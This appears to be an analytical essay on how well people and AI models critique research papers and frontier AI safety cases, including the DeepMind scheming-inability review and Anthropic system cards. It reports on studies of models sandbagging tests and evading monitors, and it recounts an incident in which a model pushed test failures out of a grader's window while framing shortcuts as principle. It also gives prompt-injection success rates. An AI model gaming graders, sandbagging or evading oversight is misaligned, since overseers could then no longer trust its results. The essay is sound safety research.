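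Some models are stricter, however. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compares six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. Four of them rated between 80 and 99 per cent of the papers as at least a weak accept, while Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet did so for 7 to 17 per cent. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27 per cent of its submissions. The models also disagreed about which papers were better, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. As with the judgements of research plans, a model's verdict depends heavily on its threshold.

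Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predicted ICLR's decisions, using 8,015 papers that had at least one AI-generated review and one other review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score 71 per cent of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the humans' advantage, because most of these papers would have had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score.

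### Feedback on human reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which a model commented on the reviews rather than on the papers. The researchers randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews receive feedback. Their system, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, which only they and the programme chairs saw.

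Reviewers later revised 27 per cent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9 per cent in the control group. Being selected for feedback added an average of 14 words to a review. Reviews revised after feedback grew by 80 words, but the reviewers who revised them may have been more conscientious to begin with, so the 14-word difference is the better estimate of the effect.

Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. The team had chosen these cases from reviewers who adopted most of the suggestions, so the result shows that the advice was good when reviewers followed it. Overall, reviewers adopted about 18 per cent of the suggestions.

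In one example, a reviewer had written that three theorems relied on an assumption usually considered strong. The system's feedback prompted the reviewer to explain why this was a problem and where the assumption might fail. In the revised review, the reviewer cited earlier work that did not need the assumption and asked why it was hard to avoid here. Similar feedback could improve a vague objection to a safety case, such as that the tests may be inadequate. But the reviewer had already found the assumption, and Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to suggest new criticisms.

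The feedback had no clear effect on the acceptance rate. ICLR accepted 32.3 per cent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The feedback could still have improved decisions, since the conference could have accepted the same number of papers but chosen better ones.

### Looking for the flaw that mattered

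Meta-reviews give a better idea of which flaws mattered than a list of every reviewer's comments. In a meta-review, an expert summarises the reviews and explains the main reasons for the decision. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) uses meta-reviews to compare human and AI reviews by the part of the paper each criticism targets and the quality it questions. Two different objections to the same experiment could therefore count as agreement.

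The decisions are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. A model that fails to predict such decisions may therefore be no worse a critic than the second committee.

Changes that authors make to their own work may be more informative. At ICML 2026, authors could get feedback from PAT, Google's reviewing tool, before submitting their papers. ICML reports that this enabled them to fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments. Authors could also record which comment made them change or withdraw a main claim, much as Defeater Cards would for safety cases. Researchers could then check where that comment appeared in the tool's review. Such records would still miss any flaw that neither the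 tool nor the authors noticed.

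## Reviews of frontier AI safety documents by people and by models

The closest thing to an answer key for a frontier AI safety case is a record of what skilled reviewers found when they examined one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* provides such a record for the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The six reviewers had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. They worked almost entirely from published documents, although DeepMind clarified the intent of its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

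Anthropic has also had its own models review its safety documents, but for a different task. It asked the models whether part of a system card fairly summarized what its staff had found.

### How DeepMind's argument fits together

DeepMind's top-level claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in internal deployment even if it were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, which is some understanding of what it is and where it is running. It infers from Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on two sets of test tasks that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

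The conclusion therefore follows if either of these lines of argument holds:

- Severe harm requires top human-level stealth, and the model lacks it.
- Severe harm requires basic situational awareness, and the model lacks it.

Each line of argument is a fallback for the other, like the grader and the recheck in the invented hacking case, so a critic who refutes only one weakens the case without overturning it. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue instead that the model lacks both abilities, partly because a stealthy model may not need to work out its situation if the prompt describes it.

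### Severe harm without stealth

The first line depends on a comparison with people. DeepMind claims that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled human to do so. DeepMind labels its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model and no worked examples, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind asserts that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company.

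According to the reviewers, the comparison needs three further premises:

1. Ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders.
2. Companies will oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee employees.
3. AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

DeepMind raises doubts about the second and third in its own paper. For example, it notes that a company might weaken oversight to save money, and that an AI can act much faster than a person.

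The reviewers dispute the first premise with counter-examples, including Knight Capital's faulty software deployment and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. In the CrowdStrike outage, a faulty update from the security company crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Neither incident required stealth, because staff had access to a privileged system and the ordinary checks failed.

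These examples have two weaknesses. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to, and Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the $1 billion financial threshold they set. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is mainly about deliberate, covert sabotage. The reviewers answer that the top-level claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, whether or not it involves scheming. The accidents are also somewhat relevant to sabotage, because a saboteur who can pass off a harmful change as an ordinary mistake may not need exceptional stealth.

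Neither accident affects the second line of argument, since the engineers at both companies knew where they worked. The reviewers' own scenarios are stronger evidence against it. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant broad access to systems close to production. The assistant changes some settings, the automatic checks pass, and a human approves the change without seeing the risk. Cloud services then fail for payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The assistant has to be able to write code, but the reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as only helpful. This scenario would defeat both lines of argument, though it is hypothetical and the reviewers rated it only moderately plausible.

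### What the tests supported

DeepMind cites expert consensus for its claim that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. The reviewers checked the sources and found that a 2022 report by Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some awareness, but doesn't specify how much. A 2024 paper by Ngo and colleagues also discusses failures that don't need situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developer rewards it. Other cited papers measure awareness but don't establish what level is dangerous.

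The eleven tests of situational awareness also overlapped. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish the task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a tool and getting information from logs, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could still fail because it lacked persistence or skill with tools.

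The reviewers considered two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model had to do something it shouldn't and remove the traces, and in the other it had to evade a monitoring system. A third test required long-term planning, so failing it might reveal little about stealth. The remaining two gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In the test of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

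The reviewers summarised the strength of the evidence in words:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational-awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails these tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
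| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence was better on how the model performed than on what it could do in deployment. To explain the difference, the reviewers wrote their own description of the deployed system, listing eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve the model's work. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model. The other ten could supply some of the abilities the model lacked. For instance, a memory store could let the model build up knowledge of its surroundings over many sessions, while each test lasted only one session.

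### A doubt that affects both lines

Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, would undermine both the stealth results and the awareness results. A model needs some situational awareness to sandbag, because it has to realise that it is being tested. The reviewers point out that DeepMind's reasoning is therefore circular, since it has to assume that the model lacks awareness in order to trust the tests that are supposed to show the lack of it.

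Doubt about an assumption that several lines of argument share can matter much more than doubt about one line. In an invented example, either of two lines is enough to support the conclusion, but both depend on the tests being valid, which has a probability of 0.85. If the tests are valid, each line has an independent 0.8 probability of holding. Confidence in the conclusion is then 0.85 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.82. Certainty that the tests are valid would add 0.144, while certainty that one line holds given valid tests would add only 0.034.

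DeepMind had already listed sandbagging among the limitations of its safety case. If numbers like these are roughly right, the case's weakest assumption was that the model was not sandbagging. The reviewers explained why this limitation was serious and pointed out that DeepMind had neither ruled out sandbagging nor argued that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers turned their main doubts into three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion, so it doesn't have to show that harm will occur.

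The first criticism is that the tests are open to sandbagging, cover only narrow tasks, and, because they measure behaviour, can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it. It also cites the failure probability that systems capable of severe harm typically have to meet, which is around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

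The second counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. A model can produce more work than people can check, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and tend to defer to automated systems. If the model also helps write the monitoring software, oversight is no longer independent of the model.

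According to the third, as well as testing the finished product, the developer has to show that the model it tested is the version it deploys, that nothing has interfered with the testing software, and that its management and safety culture would withstand commercial pressure.

The point about nine similar tasks is specific to DeepMind's case, and anyone can check it. The third counter-case, much like the complaint by Feakins and colleagues, would apply to nearly every safety case built on tests of a finished model. Since experts also raise general doubts, a comparison of experts and model critics should hold both to the same standard.

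The reviewers also judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment, though they couldn't tell whether it had. DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. If the case was a research exercise, the lack of a hazard log and quantified risk targets is less of a fault, but the objections to the tests and the comparison with employees would still apply.

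### What the first reading caught

Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these lists already included many of the problems that the team later examined in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance identified more of these problems. The team spent most of the following weeks explaining the doubts, checking sources and finding examples.

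At the end, the team compared the early lists with the finished review and found four significant points that it had not developed:

- The case considers whether the model is able to scheme, but not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model could have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but relies on human oversight, which belongs to an argument about control.

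A structured method can therefore lose doubts as well as add them, as the AI review system at AAAI did when it merged its notes. The fourth point seems especially important because a case that relies on oversight to stop the model needs evidence about the overseers, which tests of the model can't provide.

The review's final list has 20 defeaters, 10 of them marked as doubts that DeepMind had already noted. A model that only repeated the limitations section of DeepMind's paper would therefore match half the list. The other 10 are a better test of a critic. They include the breadth of the top-level claim, the possibility that a prompt could supply situational awareness, and the arbitrary pass mark in the awareness tests.

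The review is much less useful as an answer key for ranking assumptions, because it never names one as the weakest. It recommends that reviewers decide for themselves which parts of a case are weakest before they look at the developer's view. But it does not assess confidence in this case, judging that the logical problems and unresolved defeaters had to be addressed first.

### What access adds

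*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies the closest earlier work as the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports carried out by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR had more contact with the developer than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. For a pilot risk report that considered Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) let METR and an internal stress-testing team read the passages it had withheld from the public, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

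Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August 2025 and edited it after the reviews. The edits mostly clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards. In March 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Access to withheld text helps a reviewer tell whether an argument is missing or just unpublished. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety documents could see that the company had not published a full hazard analysis, but not whether it had done one. Language models had the same difficulty with engineering safety cases.

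Contact with the developer can also save time. The DeepMind reviewers say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing material. Instead, they spent much of their effort on work they would have expected from the developer, such as describing the system and listing the ways it could cause harm.

### Assumptions in scaling policies

The team also read DeepMind's scaling policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The reviewers observed that these categories leave out harm from simple mistakes and from combinations, such as a person misusing a scheming model. A safety case that follows the framework's categories relies on the assumption that they cover everything important.

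A second assumption is that if a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold, models the company develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous capability either. The safety case similarly covers immediate successors for up to four months. Meanwhile, the developer is trying to make its models more useful by improving their planning and their ability to model what people think, and these abilities also help a model act stealthily. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to say what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

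Some assumptions only become visible when a reader compares two versions of a policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a change to the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons:

| | Earlier threshold (version 3.1) | New threshold (version 3.3) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
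| Potential damage | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments that a model fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. But arguments that a model falls below the new threshold would not necessarily work for the old one, because a model could significantly help an expert team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

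The change in definition may already have affected a verdict. Twelve days later, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold. It added that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The old threshold used similar words but also required more extreme damage, so it is uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have crossed it. A reader who sees only the verdict would not know that the definition had changed. Comparing policy versions line by line is tedious for people, but a model could do it easily if given both.

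Anthropic also relies on comparisons between models. It argued that Opus 4.8 did not add to the risk from misalignment, partly on the grounds that it was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, whose risks Anthropic had already assessed. This argument assumes that a model that is less capable overall is not more dangerous in any particular respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defends a similar comparison. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests related to chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic still ranked Mythos 5 as more capable in this area based on additional evidence.

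### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's system cards

All three of these cards have a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment", and Anthropic mentions an earlier review for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview reviewed the assessment of Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft of the alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment. Mythos Preview could also send other AI agents to investigate particular points.

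Mythos Preview was asked whether the draft contained material misrepresentations or left out important concerns. Its instructions were to ignore typos and write a short opinion suitable for publication, without competitively sensitive details or claims that Anthropic couldn't substantiate.

Mythos Preview was asked in a separate note not to read earlier reviews. Without that note, it found the review of the Opus 4.7 card on Slack and wrote a very similar one. A team that uses a model to review successive drafts of a safety case should take the same precaution, or the second review may largely repeat the first. DeepMind's reviewers took a similar step by writing down their own doubts before discussing them.

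Mythos Preview found the draft broadly accurate and candid, with no false statements. It made three criticisms:

1. Anthropic had concluded that the model's speculation about graders did not affect its outward behaviour. The draft should acknowledge more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which roughly means behaving in whatever way will score well in training.
2. The model sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and there was evidence from inside the model that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft should connect the two findings.
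3. Anthropic should confirm that a claim about late training reflected a check of the version it was releasing, across the relevant types of training environment.

The first criticism is a good example of finding a weak assumption. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic saw no increase in bad behaviour, so it expected no significant new problems. That inference depends on the unstated assumption that Anthropic's tests would have detected the behaviour, which Mythos Preview questioned. The third criticism concerns another familiar assumption, that the tested model is the same as the deployed one.

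Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming. It doesn't say whether it changed the draft. The assessment stood, and Mythos Preview had not suggested overturning it.

Mythos 5 reviewed the draft of the July 2026 Opus 5 card, with nearly the same prompt. It called the draft honest and often self-critical, but identified two main shortfalls. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, although internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on their claims without checking them. It also understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.

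This time, the published review states that Anthropic made revisions in response. Anthropic also plans to study settings with several agents and to develop new measures of overconfidence. The published list of feedback from pilot users mentions overconfident claims followed by "theatrical retractions", but gives no figures.

### Fair summaries and sound arguments

These reviews had a different purpose from the review of DeepMind's case, and very different information.

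| | Review of DeepMind's case | Claude's reviews of Anthropic's cards |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Six people outside the company | A model made by the company |
| Material | Mostly published documents | A near-final draft and internal discussions |
| Question | Does the argument justify deployment? | Does the draft fairly reflect what staff found? |
| Most serious kind of finding | The evidence doesn't support the conclusion | The draft leaves out or understates a known concern |
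| Timing | After publication | Before publication |

A developer's staff may know about a problem that the published document leaves out, and an outsider is unlikely to find it. A model that can search thousands of internal messages may well be the best available reviewer for finding such problems. Both shortfalls in the Opus 5 draft were of this kind, because they came from reports and measurements the company already had.

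A document can also be a fair summary of a mistaken view. If everyone at Anthropic wrongly believed a test was reliable, Slack would contain no objections to it, and comparing the document with Slack would reveal no discrepancy. An outsider may be more likely to question the test. The reviewing model may also share blind spots with the model it reviews, since Anthropic trained both.

A reviewer who checks for candour can also pass a weak assumption because the developer has disclosed it. Mythos Preview gave the Opus 4.8 draft credit for acknowledging that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might distort the results. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 consistently rated real internal transcripts as more realistic than those from most of its tests, so a reader can doubt the assumption that its good behaviour in tests would continue in deployment. A reviewer of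 a safety case has to ask whether the conclusion survives if that assumption is false. Likewise, DeepMind deserved credit for listing ten defeaters, but the ones it left unresolved still counted against its conclusion.

### What the published card reveals

Readers can raise some doubts about the Opus 4.8 card without internal information. Anthropic says in the executive summary that the model is less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, but that safeguards close the gap in practice. This refers partly to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The results in the body of the card are mixed. The figures below are the shares of attacks that succeeded with safeguards and extended reasoning enabled.

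| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser, per attempt | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Computer use, one attempt | 5.11% | 0.61% |
| Computer use, at least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% | 14.29% |

Safeguards more than closed the gap for browsers, but left a large one for computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. There were only 14 computer-use scenarios, so the last row means attackers succeeded in eight of them against Opus 4.8 and in two against Opus 4.7. The attackers also had more chances than most real attackers would have. Even so, the summary's general statement doesn't hold for computer use.

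Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to review only the section on alignment, so this discrepancy was outside the scope of its review. But choosing which section to review involves an assumption about where the weaknesses are. A model with no special access could find the discrepancy by comparing each sentence of a summary with the results it refers to.

Another passage is relevant to Mythos Preview's first criticism. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic saw Opus 4.8 working under an automated grader that blocked it from stopping until its tests passed. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 decided that the grader was wrong, stopped writing the word "failed", and set out to generate enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of that window.

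Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare and says the model behaved better overall than its predecessors, so one incident doesn't refute its conclusion. But the incident does show that reasoning about a grader can lead to bad behaviour outside training. Mythos Preview's published review doesn't mention the incident, although doing so would have made the request for a dedicated test more persuasive.

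### Error rates and the flaws nobody found

These reviews show that people and models can find real weaknesses in frontier safety documents, but not how often they do. Anthropic agreed with much of what its models reported, which suggests that the published criticisms were mostly sound. But it published only the short opinions it had asked for. Readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate, because they wouldn't know if a model had raised ten other points that staff dismissed.

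Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Two independent reviews would allow an estimate. Suppose a team of experts finds 20 flaws in a safety case, a model finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The model found half of the experts' flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 between them, so both reviews missed about five. The true total is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for experts to notice are likely to be easy for the model too.

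DeepMind's own list of doubts and the reviewers' list can't be used in this way, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's. The six lists from the first reading would be more suitable, since each reviewer worked alone, but the published review gives only the combined findings. Publishing the lists separately would take almost no extra work.

Researchers could also use the DeepMind case to test a model directly. They would remove DeepMind's discussion of limitations from the paper, ask the model for its ten most serious doubts, and compare these with the 20 defeaters in the review. They should score the ten defeaters that DeepMind raised itself separately from the ten that the reviewers added. Experts would have to judge any doubt that isn't on the list, since the reviewers left four of their early points undeveloped.

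The choice of model would matter, because the training data of recent models may include the answers. DeepMind published its paper in May 2025 and the review is dated April 2026, while the training data for Opus 5 runs to May 2026. A single case would also give an imprecise result. If the model recovered 10 of the 20 defeaters, its true recall on similar defeaters could plausibly be from 30 to 70 per cent.

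## Stress tests of model critics for omissions, framing and shared errors

In a stress test, researchers change one thing in the document or in the critic's instructions and check whether the verdict changes as it should. They don't need a full list of the document's flaws to do this. For example, the verdict should get worse if they delete a fact that the conclusion needs, but it should stay the same if they change only the author's name.

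*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) compared how AI reviews changed after edits that broke a paper's reasoning and after edits that left it sound. The AI reviewers were bad at detecting the broken reasoning. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested seven systems on 115 of the edited papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system listed the error among the paper's weaknesses only 27 per cent of the time. All seven ran on open models, some of them small, so frontier models would probably do better.

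### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could identify what had been deleted from poems, number sequences and software changes. The models received each original and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 score, 71 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the software changes. Three of the models also took a version with lines inserted instead of deleted, and scored about 99 on the poems and at least 86 on the software changes.

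Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' design. The models work by attending to pieces of their input, and a deletion, unlike an inserted line, leaves nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a "missing line" marker at each gap, the three models' average scores rose by 16 to 22 points. But a reviewer can't use this remedy, because placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

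These models are now old, and a simple program can compare two texts. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, a listing of benchmark results, has a May 2026 entry for a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes code. The system scored 99 on the poems and 100 on the number sequences, but 45 on the software changes. Such code also needs the original text, which a critic rarely has.

A medical experiment is closer to a real review. Many doctors now use AI tools to draft notes of their consultations, and a second model, the judge, compares each note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) copied accurate notes and put one flaw in each copy. They deleted a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note scored below the accurate one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs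 when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was deleted, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A judge in normal use sees one note and has to decide whether to flag it:

| Method | Flagged notes with an omission | Flagged complete notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the note is accurate (yes or no) | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Ask also whether anything important is missing (yes or no) | 40.3% | 31.8% |
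| Ask both for a score, and combine eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the transcript's facts, then check each one, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check within one prompt, with more reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking about omissions mostly made the judge stricter, much as the aggressive prompts did for research plans. Repeated runs helped little, and an automatic prompt optimiser produced no improvement that held up on new notes. The judge improved only when it had a list of facts, because it could then check for each one instead of having to work out what was missing. Fox and colleagues set the cut-offs for the two list methods after the main run, so the results for those methods may be slightly overstated. Even so, the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions.

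The first three methods ran on a GPT model with its reasoning turned off to keep costs realistic. A Gemini judge whose reasoning could not be turned off, given an ordinary scoring prompt, found about 20 per cent of the omissions with a false alarm rate below 4 per cent. Current models that reason at length may therefore do better than the table suggests, although Gemini was still much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts.

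Both list methods failed when a deleted fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. A similar failure could easily occur in a safety case. The summary might refer to the AI model's "full capabilities" as if an earlier chapter had established them, and a critic checking for that premise would find the phrase and fail to report the premise as missing.

A critic also has to judge which omissions matter. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same medical details without guidance, they agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18). A different pair of models, grading a larger set of details with a written rubric, reached 0.66. The rubric may not explain the whole difference, but writing down what counts as serious is an easy precaution before asking models to rank assumptions.

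### Unstated premises and unlisted hazards

In these experiments, the model always had a source that contained the missing text. The models in *AbsenceBench* had the original, and the medical judge had the transcript. A critic looking for an unstated premise in a safety case may have no such source, because the case's authors never wrote the premise down. It has to list the premises itself before it can check for gaps.

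Models are worse at writing complete lists than at judging individual items. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or wrote out every word that fitted. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. When models reviewed finished lists with planted mistakes, they caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check a listed item directly but has to redo much of the author's work to find a missing one.

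Reasoning before answering cut the gap for GPT-5.1 from 0.26 to 0.01. Chen and colleagues found that this worked where a compact rule defined the list, but it did not reliably help with writing software tests, where the models had to work out the requirements from a description. Listing the hazards of an AI system is more like writing software tests, because no rule defines what belongs on the list.

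Formal logic helps show when an argument is missing a premise. In *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether a set of formal medical statements was enough to prove a conclusion. With one to four necessary statements missing, its F1 was about 0.93. This gives some support to Bloomfield and Rushby's demand that each step in a safety case be deductive. But logic would show only that the argument needs the premise "these are all the hazards", not which hazard its authors forgot, so an unlisted hazard is even harder to find than an unstated premise.

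The most promising remedy is to get a list from somewhere else. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could spot chains of reasoning with a step left out:

| Prompt | Detected omissions | Sound chains flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General request to check the reasoning | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Request aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

The list of error types worked best of the three, more than doubling detection without adding false alarms. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead used the research literature as an outside source and report that it helped models give more concrete criticism.

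For a safety case, the list could come from the critical questions for each argument scheme, hazards recorded for similar systems, or a description of the system's parts, such as the one DeepMind's reviewers wrote. A hazard that appears in none of these sources would still be missed.

### When the prompt implies a flaw

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that it is a bad idea to seek a tough review by telling a model that the safety case contains a fatal flaw and asking it to find the flaw. The paper measured how often a note about the work being assessed changed AI judges' verdicts. Notes stating that a particular fault was present had far more effect than notes asking the judges to check for it. The effect also grew as the wording became more confident, from "might" to "definitely", and was largest when the note claimed to come from an expert in the field. Naming a source without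 asserting anything had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

The judges were also easier to push toward condemning good work than approving bad work. On four of five datasets, notes asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes asserting success. Models do find fault with sound work when told it has one, so an expert's confident but mistaken doubt could spread to every model that reads it. Like DeepMind's reviewers, models should therefore record their own doubts before they see anyone else's.

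Milder prompts can have a similar effect. On the astrophysics papers, the 471-word prompt from Zubeldia and colleagues, which only named kinds of error, raised the three main models' detection rates by 8 to 16 percentage points compared with a plain request for a review. But 17 to 27 per cent of the models' objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false, compared with 1 to 9 per cent under the plain request. The long, detailed prompt reduced this share to between 3 and 6 per cent, but did not reduce it on the machine-learning papers.

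Models that review code show the same tendency to reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models wrongly rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain their verdicts and suggest corrections. But *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which covers code for designing computer chips, found that asking for the reasoning before the verdict was the most effective remedy it tried. The two results may be compatible, because asking for corrections implies that the code has errors, whereas asking for reasoning first does not.

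*RTLReviewBench* also recommends that benchmarks use real bugs where possible, because its artificial bugs hid how many bugs the reviewers missed. Planted flaws in safety cases could similarly make critics look better than they are.

Without a leading prompt, models seem less prone to invent serious flaws. *PRISM* (2026) found that about 4 to 16 per cent of the flaws reported in AI reviews of research papers were invented, depending on the system, and that all the invented flaws were minor. This is hard to reconcile with the open models that claimed to find "clear errors" in most ordinary journal articles. The results may differ because those models had to say directly whether an article contained such errors.

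*FramingQA* (2026) tested nine fairly small models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. It kept the facts fixed and reworded the questions, sometimes so that they presupposed something false. Models with good average accuracy could still be almost completely unreliable across a full set of rewordings. A simple check for a safety case would be to ask the critic both "why might this premise fail?" and "why is this premise sound?", then see whether its estimate of the premise's probability stays the same.

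### Confidence, authority and authorship

A model critic could be too lenient because safety cases are written to persuade and because the people who request a review often wrote the case. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models give more favourable feedback when users claim a piece of work as their own.

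*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models objected less often to false statements attributed to a textbook than to similar ones attributed to a friend. When they did object, they often mixed the correction with agreement, so a reader could miss the correction. Models might also object less often to a safety case that frequently cites standards and expert consensus, like the consensus DeepMind cited on situational awareness.

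Evidence is mixed on whether language models favour papers by well-known authors. Xi and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that they do, but *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found almost no effect of author identity on scores in nearly 10,000 reviews by two models. Those models also missed most of the 145 planted errors, which is a more basic problem. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the paper roughly doubled the number they found.

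Hiding the names of a safety case's authors is worth doing because it is easy, but it is probably more important that the person asking for the review doesn't say the work is theirs or reveal what verdict they hope for.

Instructions against sycophancy have had uneven effects. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), they generally made models' critiques of arguments less positive, though that doesn't necessarily make the critiques more accurate. But in a test of personal advice, one model still accepted the user's framing at least 93 per cent of the time under every remedy tested.

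### Judging work from the same family

A developer may well use one of its own models to draft a safety case and another to review it. The reviewer might favour the draft because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. This bias, called self-preference, is hard to measure because a model's high ratings of its own answers may be accurate.

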